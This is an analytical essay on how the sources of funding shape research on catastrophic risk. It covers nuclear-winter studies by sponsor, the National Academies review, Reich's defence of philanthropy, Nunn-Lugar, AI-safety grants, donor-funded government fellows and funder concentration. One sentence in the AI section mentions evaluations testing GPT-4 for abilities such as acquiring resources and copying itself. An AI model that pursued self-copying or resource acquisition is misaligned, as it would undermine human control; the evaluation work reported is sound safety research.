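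In 2007 Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Brian Toon of the University of Colorado, one of Turco's original co-authors, revived research on nuclear winter by studying a smaller war. They and their colleagues calculated that if India and Pakistan exploded 100 bombs of the size used on Hiroshima, the average global temperature would fall by 1.25°C and stay lower for years, with 10 percent less rain and snow. The National Science Foundation paid for the work through grants that were not specifically for research on nuclear winter. One advantage of such open grants is that they let researchers return to a question that no agency was pursuing.

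Later funders often had a declared interest in disarmament. A Swiss foreign ministry task force on nuclear disarmament paid for one study of the same war, and Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons paid for another. Both studies found cooling similar to Robock and Toon's.

The largest change came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In their proposal to the foundation, *Environmental and Human Impacts of Nuclear War*, Robock and Toon (2017) promised to study every step from the choice of targets to the price and availability of food. They planned to consult nuclear experts, including a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, on which wars were credible. Engineers would estimate how much burnable material modern cities contained, since the existing figures mostly dated from before the 1990s. The proposal cites surveys with widely varying results, from 288 megajoules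 of burnable material per square metre in Canadian basement living rooms and 807 in Canadian kitchens to between 1,135 and 1,400 in old high-rise flats in Hong Kong.

Robock and Toon said openly that they expected their results to interest campaigns to reduce nuclear weapons, and wrote that their earlier work had already informed the movement for a global ban. They also hoped to influence the targeting plans of nuclear states.

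The grant led to a series of papers on crops, fisheries, the oceans and the economy, the subjects the 1986 programme had left out. In the best known, Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill 27 million people directly and more than 250 million through hunger. Such estimates often assume that people would not adapt, for instance by planting different crops, so the true toll could be lower. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, has also funded research on the effects of nuclear war.

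Robock and Toon's group also returned to a war between the superpowers. In *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) put 150 million tonnes of soot into two climate models, and in both the world cooled by more than 8°C. That supports the climate part of the theory, but they assumed the amount of soot, which is the part other scientists dispute.

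### The weapons laboratories disagree

In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied the same 100-bomb war with money from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Reisner's team simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, and concluded that the war would not cause a nuclear winter.

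Reisner's team at Los Alamos used the same climate model as Mills and colleagues, a group from two universities and the National Center for Atmospheric Research, who had found in 2014 that cooling would reach 1.6°C. When Reisner's team started the model with 5 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere, it produced about as much cooling as earlier studies had found, so the disagreement did not come from the climate model.

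The amount of soot explains little of the difference either. The fires in the Los Alamos simulation produced about 3.7 million tonnes, roughly three-quarters as much, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain and snow can remove it.

The dispute is therefore mainly about how high the soot rises, which depends on the fire. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two studies, also traces their conclusions to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. With enough fuel and little wind, many small fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives smoke upwards in a single column. Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the fire in the Los Alamos simulation was not typical of a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city. In reply, Reisner's team simulated a much heavier fuel load. This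 produced a firestorm, but they still found that little of the soot rose high enough to last.

Livermore then ran its own study, also with NNSA money. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a 2020 paper by Wagman and colleagues, used a weather model to simulate individual smoke plumes and passed the results to a global climate model. The simulated smoke rose higher than earlier studies had suggested, so the effect on the climate was larger than Los Alamos had found, but it did not last as long as Mills and colleagues had predicted.

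| Study of the India–Pakistan war | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robock, Toon and colleagues, 2007 | National Science Foundation | 1.25°C of cooling, lasting for years |
| Swiss-funded study | Swiss foreign ministry task force | Similar |
| Swedish-funded study | Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons | Similar |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | NNSA | Small effects, no nuclear winter |
| Livermore, 2020 | NNSA | Larger than Los Alamos found, shorter than Mills and colleagues found |

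### Inputs or sponsors?

The recent results do differ by funder, and the historian Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, thinks this is no accident. He argues that the weapons laboratories gain from a strategy that includes the ability to strike first. That strategy makes less sense if smoke from a successful attack would ruin the attacker's own harvests. He adds that the laboratories have far more resources than universities but do not work with the academics who have studied the problem for decades. He also cites a Los Alamos scientist who, when asked in 2023 how soot falls back to earth, went on to talk about national security and the need for scientists to be "very even handed".

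That remark suggests the scientist had the policy debate in mind, but it doesn't show whether the fire simulation was wrong. The longer record also fits Ross's argument badly. In the 1980s the same laboratories produced several of the severe predictions, and in 2020 Livermore contradicted Los Alamos on an important point while working for the same sponsor.

Researchers on the other side have commitments too. Robock and Toon argue publicly for abolishing nuclear weapons, and several papers on the India–Pakistan war scenario end with calls for disarmament. The agreement among civil and donor-funded studies is also weaker evidence than the number of funders suggests, because Toon's group and the Swedish-funded team both assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, a figure taken from Hiroshima. If that figure is wrong for modern cities, both studies are wrong in the same way.

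But not all donors in this field want alarming results. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 guide for philanthropists, calls the science of nuclear winter "shoddy". A grantmaker choosing between nuclear war, pandemics and AI has good reason to want an accurate estimate, because an exaggerated one would lead it to misspend its money.

The differences in results therefore come from the inputs, above all the fuel load and the height of the soot. Sponsorship could still matter by affecting which inputs a team finds reasonable. A researcher who thinks nuclear war would devastate the world may readily accept a Hiroshima-sized fire, while one at a weapons laboratory may be quicker to look for reasons why smoke would stay low. To find out, each team could run its models with the other's fuel and fires. If the results then agree, the remaining question is what the buildings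 contain, which surveyors can answer regardless of who funds them.

The history of one field can't settle how much the funder matters, partly because nobody assigned sponsors to scientists at random. The laboratories already employed experts on weapons and fires, while Open Philanthropy chose climate scientists whose conclusions it knew. Their results might differ because of their training, even if their sponsors had no influence. There are also only two recent studies from the weapons laboratories. But the record does show that defence money doesn't always buy a reassuring answer. It also shows a benefit of having several funders. The laboratories simulated a step that academics had mostly assumed, and donors paid for work on hunger that the government had put off.

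### The study that Congress ordered

Congress asked for an independent review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which led to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The NNSA, which had funded both sceptical and alarming research on nuclear winter, also paid for this review of that research, under a contract. The 15-member committee included Katherine Lundquist of Livermore and Nicole Lovenduski of the University of Colorado, whose work on the oceans was funded by the Open Philanthropy grant (National Academies' list of members; review by Scouras and colleagues).

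The committee examined each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, but did no modelling of its own. It left out radioactive fallout, which was not part of its task. It proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. Uncertainty builds up from step to step, but the committee thought it was especially large for fires and their emissions and for how people would respond. Los Alamos and its critics disagree about the fires, and the committee did not say which side was right.

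The National Academies' main recommendation was model comparisons, in which several teams run different models on the same inputs. Climate scientists have long used this method to find out why their models disagree. The National Academies also wanted the NNSA to bring together experts to draw up more realistic war scenarios, and to coordinate better mapping of what could burn in cities.

These proposals would give a weapons agency a large influence on the inputs that matter most. Its military planners know more than academics about likely targets, and Robock and Toon accept that bombs on missile silos in a desert would produce much less soot than bombs on cities. But if only the NNSA chose the targets, critics would have reason to suspect that it had chosen ones that don't burn well. Publishing the scenarios and letting other funders add their own would reduce this problem.

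Secrecy is a more serious weakness. In the first phase of the study, members with security clearances used classified information to evaluate computer models of the smoke and other particles from nuclear detonations and fires. This is the most disputed part of the science, and outsiders cannot check how the committee handled it. Some of the information may need protection because it concerns the design or use of weapons, but that reason does not apply to the contents of an ordinary block of flats.

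The academies and the NNSA held a joint launch in June 2025, where the message was to concentrate less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. The committee had a good reason for this, though it may sound like the sponsor's preference. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist today, and some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. Researchers who study catastrophic risk still have to consider the worst cases, because most of the expected deaths may come from them. A United Nations panel is due to publish a separate study in 2027, which will offer a check from a different sponsor. Ross notes that the United States abstained when the General Assembly voted to create the panel, and that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote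 in favour.

### What the rest of the money buys

Climate research is a small part of the work on nuclear risk, which also includes arms control, the protection of bomb materials and communication between governments in a crisis. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the guide for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, thinks much of the money that government spends outside its own offices is poorly targeted. The funders include the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Strategic Command's academic network and, until its closure, the Minerva programme, and the national laboratories are among the recipients. Defence contractors also support think tanks that favour the newest weapons. Officials respond to the incentives of their own organisations, so they mostly pay for work that supports existing weapons programmes and conventional opinion, though Ruhl doesn't think any of these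 funders want a war.

Ruhl's account is an informed observer's impression, not a count of grants. The nuclear winter research of the 1980s is partly an exception, since it was paid for with defence money and challenged conventional opinion. But the departments that funded it made no clear change to their plans as a result, which fits Ruhl's account.

Private funding is much smaller, and it has been shrinking. From 2014 to 2020 philanthropists gave about $47 million a year to nuclear security, of which about $15 million (32 percent) came from the MacArthur Foundation, the largest private funder. In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million in grants, the last of them due in 2023. Its departure left roughly $30 million a year from other donors. The 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX then removed a large new foundation that many had expected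 to help fill the gap.

One can argue that MacArthur's departure hardly matters. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, estimates that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on preventing nuclear war, nearly all of it from governments. One critic of the concern about MacArthur used a central estimate of $4 billion. By that estimate, philanthropy supplied only about 1 percent of spending even before MacArthur left, and MacArthur's own grants were less than half of 1 percent. Some organisations also have savings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large nonprofit in the field, spent $5.5 million more than it received in 2022 but still had net assets of $79 million.

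The strength of this argument depends on what the $4 billion buys. Ruhl suspects the estimate includes reactor safety and perhaps some upkeep of the weapons themselves. In one database of peace and security funding, the largest grant under "nuclear issues" came from a US government agency and paid to store spent reactor fuel. Other items clearly reduce the danger. Guarding enriched uranium makes it harder to build a bomb, and fewer nuclear states probably means fewer chances of a nuclear war. No foundation could pay to protect every stockpile, so MacArthur's departure makes very little difference to that work.

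Donors may provide a much larger share of the money for independent research on how a nuclear war might start, spread or end. Suppose that this research, together with policy work outside government, receives 1 percent of the $4 billion, or $40 million, and all of the remaining $30 million from donors. Donors would then supply 43 percent of the total, and another exit like MacArthur's would be a serious loss. The 1 percent is invented, since nobody has published a good breakdown, but official budgets for related work can be small. The State Department bureau responsible for arms control and verification had about $31 million in fiscal year 2013, roughly what all philanthropists together were giving ten years later.

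More private money would not necessarily go to what governments neglect. Founders Pledge found that donors had given very little for work on limiting a nuclear war after the first bomb has gone off, such as hotlines that would still function and plans to stop the fighting from spreading. It suggests donors may have avoided the subject for ideological reasons. Some people fear such work would make a nuclear war look winnable and therefore more likely, a danger that Founders Pledge takes seriously. But a war that stops after a few explosions would kill far fewer people than one that escalates. Ruhl thinks the large donors in this field see the world in much the same way, so a question that both they and the government dislike may go unfunded.

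## The case for philanthropy and the objection from democracy

A rich donor can pay for research that no voter asked for. This is useful if voters and politicians neglect catastrophes, but it also gives a few people unusual power over public priorities. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, considers both points in *Just Giving* (2018), a book about the place of private foundations in a democracy. He calls foundations plutocratic because their influence depends on their endowments and not on votes. He still defends them with two arguments that he had made in a 2013 essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013).

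Reich calls the first argument pluralism:

1. Elected governments mostly provide what a majority wants, and companies provide what customers will pay for.
2. Some public goods are valuable but attract neither a majority nor customers.
3. Foundations need neither, so they can pay for such goods.
4. Foundations therefore widen the range of public goods and weaken the hold of official opinion.

He calls the second discovery:

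1. A democracy has to keep finding out which policies solve its problems.
2. This takes experiments, some of which last for decades and many of which fail.
3. Politicians facing elections and companies facing competitors avoid such experiments, but a foundation faces neither.
4. A foundation can therefore run the experiment, and voters and officials can decide whether the state should adopt the result.

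Research on catastrophic risk seems to fit both arguments. Few voters demand it, and it might take many years to find out whether a method for controlling future AI systems works. Reich and the philosopher Chiara Cordelli also argue that foundations can serve future generations, whom elected governments tend to neglect.

### Reich's doubts and conditions

Reich has reservations about pluralism. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, a reply to critics of his essay, he points out that ordinary citizens' donations can also support a variety of causes. The rich have unusual preferences, and the variety their foundations add reflects those preferences. In nuclear security, for example, Founders Pledge found that large donors had mostly ignored how to limit a war once it has started.

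Reich thinks discovery is the better defence, though government can also experiment. American states can try different policies, and the NSF funds uncertain research. But foundations are better protected from politics. He cites a Senate vote to stop the NSF from funding nearly all political science. A more recent example is the grants that the NSF ended midway in 2025. He adds that discovery costs the public less when private assets pay for most of it.

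These are reasons to think that foundations could take useful risks, but they are not evidence that foundations do so. In 2013, Reich said he didn't know whether foundations actually carry out bold experiments. In *Rob Reich Responds*, Reich (2018) accepted the historian Benjamin Soskis's criticism that his book does not judge any current donor. Many foundations are cautious, especially small ones without professional staff. Reich suspects that established foundations avoid risk to protect their reputations, so he favours a commitment to spend all the money by a fixed date. Giving Compass, a guide for donors, lists time limits and peer review among his proposals.

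The discovery argument also depends on the government being willing to take over programmes that work. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Reich's examples are the 911 emergency number and Pell Grants, which help American students pay for university. Both began as experiments funded by philanthropy. The magazine expected some foundation leaders to object that the government no longer expands such programmes. If they are right, donors have to keep paying for successful programmes and have less money for new experiments.

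### Soviet nuclear weapons, 1983–1991

The Nunn-Lugar programme is a good test of the discovery argument, because donors paid for the early research and the US defence budget paid for what followed. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, began a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983. Under its president, David Hamburg, it paid for research on arms control and for meetings between American and Soviet experts. The MacArthur Foundation, another large funder, gave $5 million over five years in 1989 to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank where researchers were working out how the two countries could reduce nuclear dangers together.

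By late 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. A Harvard team led by the physicist Ashton Carter wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a Carnegie-funded study of how control over those weapons could fail. The table follows the accounts that Soskis collected in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013) for a study of what the foundations had achieved.

| Date in 1991 | Event |
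|---|---|
| August | A coup against Mikhail Gorbachev fails. Senator Sam Nunn visits Moscow and returns worried about the weapons. |
| 13 November | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw a plan to send aid to the Soviet Union, after strong opposition in Congress. |
| 19 November | Hamburg brings Carter and two colleagues to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Carter and the senators' staff start drafting a new bill the same day. |
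| 21 November | Carter briefs 16 senators over breakfast. |
| 25 November | The Senate votes 86 to 8 for $500 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. |
| 12 December | President Bush signs the act, which in its final form allows up to $400 million from the defence budget. |

The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) says in its own history that the Harvard report "led to" the act. The timing somewhat supports this. One plan failed, senators heard the research, and a similar plan passed 12 days later, with several senators changing sides. Nunn and Lugar said it was the most abrupt change of opinion they had seen in the Senate.

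But other things besides the briefing also changed in those 12 days. Lugar was a Republican, so the new bill had support from both parties. It also dealt more narrowly with weapons, so senators could present it as defence spending instead of foreign aid. Soviet officials had been asking for help in Washington, and one scholar thinks they did more than anyone to convince the senators of the urgency. But their visits had begun in October, before the first plan failed, so they explain the sudden reversal less well.

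Nunn had wanted such a law before he saw the Harvard study, and his staff knew the subject. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the foundations, but almost certainly not as fast. Congress was days from its winter recess, so a delay would have pushed the bill into 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The foundations probably also improved the bill, since Carter helped write it. Soskis could not establish how many of its provisions came from the study, or whether the universities would have paid for the research themselves.

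The value of passing the law a few months sooner depends on what the Pentagon did with the time. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in the 1990s that the programme had become a Pentagon bureaucracy that achieved little for its money. If the early work was that slow, the extra months may have mattered less. The later results were large. By the end of 2009 the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines. In 1994 an American team removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 bombs.

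The case fits Reich's argument only loosely. The foundations paid for a group of experts, and for years of meetings at which those experts came to know senators and Soviet officials, rather than testing a small version of the programme and handing it to the state. They had also prepared for a different danger, a war between two stable superpowers. A former member of the Harvard team said that Congress might have lacked content for its law without the research, and that the two sides might never have met without their earlier relationships. An agency that had to justify its spending every year would have struggled to defend those relationships before the crisis.

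### AI risk before 2023

Donors also paid for research on AI risk for at least a decade before governments took much interest. In November 2023 Britain opened an AI Safety Institute and the United States announced its own. This seems to fit Reich's account, in which donors take the early risk and the state follows.

An obvious alternative explanation is the popularity of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had millions of users within months of its release in November 2022. Governments would have wanted to test such systems even if no philanthropist had worried about them.

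The donors probably had more effect on what the institutes did than on whether they existed. Without them, officials might have concentrated on fraud, discrimination and cybersecurity, and given less attention to the loss of human control. Donors had also paid to develop the expertise the institutes needed. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that received money from Open Philanthropy. The center had tested an early version of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, such as acquiring resources and copying itself. AI companies employed people with similar skills, but a government that hired only from them would have had inspectors with close ties to the firms they inspected.

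Donors may also have added to the danger. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes, and gave it $30 million in 2017. OpenAI had other wealthy supporters and might have succeeded without the grant, but if the grant helped, it helped build the company whose product started the current AI race. Reich treats a failed experiment as a loss for the donor, who can afford it, but an experiment with a dangerous technology can also harm people who never agreed to it.

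The state has taken over much less of the cost of AI safety work than it did of work on Soviet weapons. Private funders expect to give far more for AI safety this year than they did before governments set up AI safety institutes. When a government takes over work that donors started, it also decides what the work is for, and in AI, governments have changed the aims. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

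### The objection from democracy

If donors did direct governments' attention to catastrophic AI risk, they succeeded at exactly what their critics object to. The objection goes like this:

1. In a democracy, citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence what the government does.
2. A large donor has far more influence than other citizens, because of wealth.
3. Tax relief makes the public pay part of the cost of that influence.
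4. No voter can remove the donor or cancel the grants.
5. So donors should not shape public priorities unless the public gains something that it could not get in a fairer way.

The third premise is the easiest to put into numbers. If two people each give $1,000 to charity and deduct it from their taxable income, the richer donor, taxed at 35 percent on that income, gets $350 back, while the other, taxed at 12 percent, gets $120. Reich considers this indefensible and would replace the deduction with a tax credit that refunds the same share of everyone's gifts up to a limit. That would remove the unequal subsidy, but a billionaire could still pay for far more research than anyone else.

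The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings goes further in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*. She proposes that the state reduce the tax relief and spend the money saved on a contest open to everyone, with a jury or a lottery choosing the winners. She doubts that official opinion leaves out the views of the rich, or that rich people are especially good at helping their fellow citizens. Reich replied that the NSF already does much the same, though its expert reviewers have more in common with a foundation's staff than with a jury of citizens.

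Saunders-Hastings's proposal could greatly reduce funding for catastrophic-risk research. If all of the $1.8 billion that private funders expect to give for AI safety this year attracted tax relief of 35 percent, the state could recover $630 million. But the contest would spread that money over every subject, and some donors would give less. She accepts that the public might have to make up a shortfall. Someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people will see the lost research funding as a large sacrifice for fairness, while someone who doubts the danger will see it as an advantage.

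### Donor-funded staff in government

The dispute turned to a specific case in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Bordelon, 2023). The article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, argued that the network was putting an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023) described the influence as covert in Fortune.

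The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year government posts. Horizon reasons that officials understood social media too late and could do the same with AI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy. Some fellows went to the Defense Department, so donors were also paying for expertise inside the security agencies. Others went to think tanks such as RAND. Members of the House of Representatives later criticized RAND's AI research in a letter.

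Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that Open Philanthropy's preferred policy, a licence for advanced AI, would help the companies in its own network. Only a few firms could meet the requirements, so the largest would become harder to challenge. That is a drawback of licensing, but it does not show that the donors intended to protect those companies. People who fear advanced AI have their own reason to want licences. Effective altruists also tend to favour limits on chip exports, even though these reduce American chipmakers' sales.

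Open Philanthropy's reply appears in The New American, a right-wing magazine that summarised the article. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon was a separate organisation and that its founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that Open Philanthropy had any say in how Horizon screened, trained or placed the fellows. The law allows such arrangements, and other groups use them, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed AI fellows in Congress with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

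Levine's reply answers the charge that Open Philanthropy controlled the fellows, but not the charge that it influenced policy. A funder can change the advice an office hears without choosing the fellows, by paying for a programme whose applicants mostly share its concerns. The biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos has raised a related worry about her own field. However, the fellows work for elected members and officials, who can ignore their advice. Politico's reporting shows that the fellows had access to lawmakers, which is weaker evidence of influence than an example of a law they changed.

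Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, defends foundation-backed advocacy in Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*. He regards advocacy as one of the main ways citizens use their rights to free speech and assembly. A ban on foundation-backed advocacy would also silence charities that have no other source of money. But a right to speak does not obviously include a right to pay the salary of a lawmaker's adviser.

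Nunn-Lugar is an awkward precedent for critics of the fellowships. Carter, a foundation-funded researcher, helped Senate staff write a law that committed hundreds of millions of public dollars. He and another Carnegie-funded expert, William Perry, later ran the programme from inside the Pentagon. Few people now complain about this. When the historian Diane Ravitch criticised foundations for promoting school reform, Reich asked whether she would have minded if they had promoted reforms she liked. Critics of the AI fellows could ask themselves the same question.

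Carter, however, came to the senators as the author of a study that others could read and dispute. A fellow's advice is mostly private, and outsiders may not know who pays the fellow's salary. Each office could reduce this problem by publishing the names of its outside-funded staff, who funds them and what they work on.

### Is defence money more accountable?

Defence spending has the formal accountability that philanthropy lacks. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress approves the budget every year, and its auditors can investigate how the Pentagon spends the money. Congress can also order research on catastrophic risk, as it did with the National Academies' study of nuclear war, whereas nobody outside a foundation can order the foundation to study a neglected question.

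In practice, people need to be able to see the spending as well as stop it.

| Kind of money | What the public can see | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Every grant, in a yearly tax return | The donor or trustees |
| A donor's own company | Whatever the donor chooses to publish | The donor |
| Unclassified defence research | Budget lines, grant calls and most awards | Congress, the president and Pentagon officials |
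| Classified defence research | Little beyond broad totals | The same, but few members of Congress know the details |

A foundation is often easier to examine than a defence programme, although the public has less power over it. Some donors now avoid even the duty to publish grants by giving through private companies. But defence secrecy can last much longer than a donor's. Researchers at the National Security Archive had to file declassification requests with several government departments to study Nunn-Lugar, a programme that most people regard as a success. The Pentagon also failed its first seven full audits, from 2018 to 2024, because auditors could not get enough evidence to judge its accounts.

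Small research programmes get little attention even when they are public. The $40 million the Pentagon has announced for AI Forge is about 0.02% of its research and development budget, so few voters or members of Congress are likely to examine it. In March 2025, officials cancelled 91 social science studies without a vote in Congress. Those officials answered to an elected president, but voters had not chosen him for his views on social science grants.

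Civil agencies are publicly controlled and more open than the Pentagon, so someone who objects to donors on democratic grounds has more reason to favour the NSF. The democratic argument for defence funding is weakest for the most secret programmes, because voters cannot correct a programme they do not know exists.

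## Dependence on a few large donors

The democratic objection concerns donors' power over the public. Researchers who live on grants have a more practical worry that one donor's taste, mistakes or bad year can affect almost everyone in their field. The severity of this risk depends on funder concentration, the share of a field's money that comes from its largest source or few largest sources.

### How concentrated the money is

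The simplest measure of dependence is the largest funder's share of the total. It doesn't show whether the rest comes from one other funder or from fifty, so economists also square every funder's share and add up the results. A field with a single funder scores 1, and a field with ten equal funders scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal funders that would produce it.

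The table applies both measures to AI safety grants expected in 2026, using the 1 November edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin*. This edition lowers the estimate for Longview Philanthropy from $350 million to $200 million and roughly doubles the estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | 54.0% | 0.292 |
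| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 13.5% | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| Seven others together | $138 million | 7.5% | 0.001 |
| Total | $1,852 million | 100% | 0.330 |

Three equal funders would produce a score of 0.33. In 2025 Coefficient supplied 72 percent of the money and the score was 0.54, equivalent to slightly fewer than two equal funders. The field has become less concentrated, but its score is still three times the 0.18 above which US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated, although those guidelines are meant to protect customers from high prices.

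The figures need two corrections, which nearly cancel out. First, Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including more than $100 million for biosecurity, according to a message from the foundation in *Open Thread 428*, a blog's weekly notices. Second, Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, began donating this year to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn had previously financed. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million the fund recommended in its main round. Subtracting $100 million from Coefficient's total and adding the $29 million gives a share of 53 percent.

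Moskovitz's gift also shows that the people who provide the money need not be the ones who choose the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now has two donors but twelve people recommending grants. Coefficient has a single grantmaking staff but several donors. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that more than $200 million of the $1 billion Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025 came from people other than Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The risk of a sudden loss of money depends on how many separate fortunes fund the grants, while the risk of conformity depends more on how many people choose them.

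A single organisation can depend on a large donor far more than the field as a whole does. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists donations of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. Among those with a stated amount, about $47.8 million has come from Coefficient since 2022 and $2.2 million from all other donors, which puts Coefficient's share at about 96 percent. Its share of Epoch AI's total income is somewhat lower, because Epoch AI also does paid work.

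### Fear of offending the funder

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. They argued that existential-risk research relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines a utilitarian concern for vast numbers of future people with the hope that technology will transform humanity. They wrote that most of humanity does not share these views and that the field lacked a rigorous method for studying risk. They called for a wider range of people to study the dangers and for more democratic control over the response.

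Cremer said that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical, and that it had gone through 28 versions. Some reviewers disagreed courteously and improved it. By her account, others, including senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared that they and their institutions would lose funding from Open Philanthropy and similar donors if central figures in effective altruism were criticised. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, and that several effective altruists had thanked them privately and said they would not have dared to write such a paper.

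Cremer wrote that she didn't know whether the fear was justified. She later wrote that the senior scholars' reasons had not convinced her and that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the fear was unjustified. She was worried because people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and grants acted on it anyway.

Her critics gave more weight to the lack of evidence. One of them, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the Future of Humanity Institute had dozens of researchers and steady grants, and thought it inconceivable that one paper would end its funding. Kemp's centre was not in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no grant to lose. The same critic, who had spent years among the movement's leaders, had looked for a documented case of a funder punishing criticism and found none. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism,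 apologised for what the pair had gone through and offered to fund other people who wanted to criticise the movement's ideas.

These replies are good evidence about the funder but weaker evidence about researchers, because researchers who stay silent leave no record. Suppose a researcher thinks a paper has a 5 percent chance of offending the funder who pays their entire $300,000 budget. The expected loss is $15,000, and the paper earns nothing. If five funders each paid a fifth of the budget and only one might take offence, the expected loss would be $3,000. The 5 percent estimate may be far too high, but even an unfounded fear has a large effect when one funder dominates.

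Coefficient funds some people who publish criticism of it. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, reports an accusation that the foundation chooses its grants to suit Anthropic. Transformer is a news site that names Coefficient as its primary funder. A decision by the Survival and Flourishing Fund is more awkward for the field. In October the fund withdrew the rest of a recommended grant to an AI safety researcher, citing public statements that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. Withdrawing a grant over public statements is different from punishing a paper on methodology, but researchers can no longer assume that their public statements never affect their grants.

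A promise to tolerate criticism is hard to make effective, because a funder must also be free to reject weak research. People often find fault with arguments for conclusions they dislike, so a critic who is refused a grant cannot tell whether the funder objected to the quality of the work or to its conclusion. Having more funders would help if they judged proposals independently, since five separate rejections are fairly good evidence that a proposal is poor, while one rejection from the only large funder is weak evidence.

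### The pull towards extreme scenarios

Concentrated funding can also change a field's priorities without anyone feeling intimidated. By 2019 Open Philanthropy had become a major funder of biosecurity, a field with little other private money. Its largest grants went to a few established organisations, such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which received $16 million in 2017. The foundation was mainly interested in global catastrophic biological risks, meaning biological disasters that would overwhelm governments everywhere. In a 2019 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*, the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos argued that its grants were pulling researchers towards these extreme and very unlikely scenarios and away from more probable dangers.

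A large donor can steer the research agenda without giving instructions. Researchers who want to keep their staff describe their next project in terms the donor cares about, and students choose topics that lead to jobs.

One reply is that the extreme scenarios deserved more attention. A 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 4 billion people amounts to an expected 400,000 deaths a year. A 1-in-50 chance each year of an outbreak that kills a million people amounts to 20,000. This comparison depends on the first probability. If it is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll falls to 400 and Lentzos's priorities look right. Nobody has data that could settle which figure is right, which is a reason not to let one foundation's estimate set priorities for a whole field.

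The foundation's money was additional, so it took no funding from work on ordinary outbreaks. But it could still draw people away from other work, because biosecurity has a limited number of experienced researchers, and those who write about engineered pandemics have less time for laboratory accidents.

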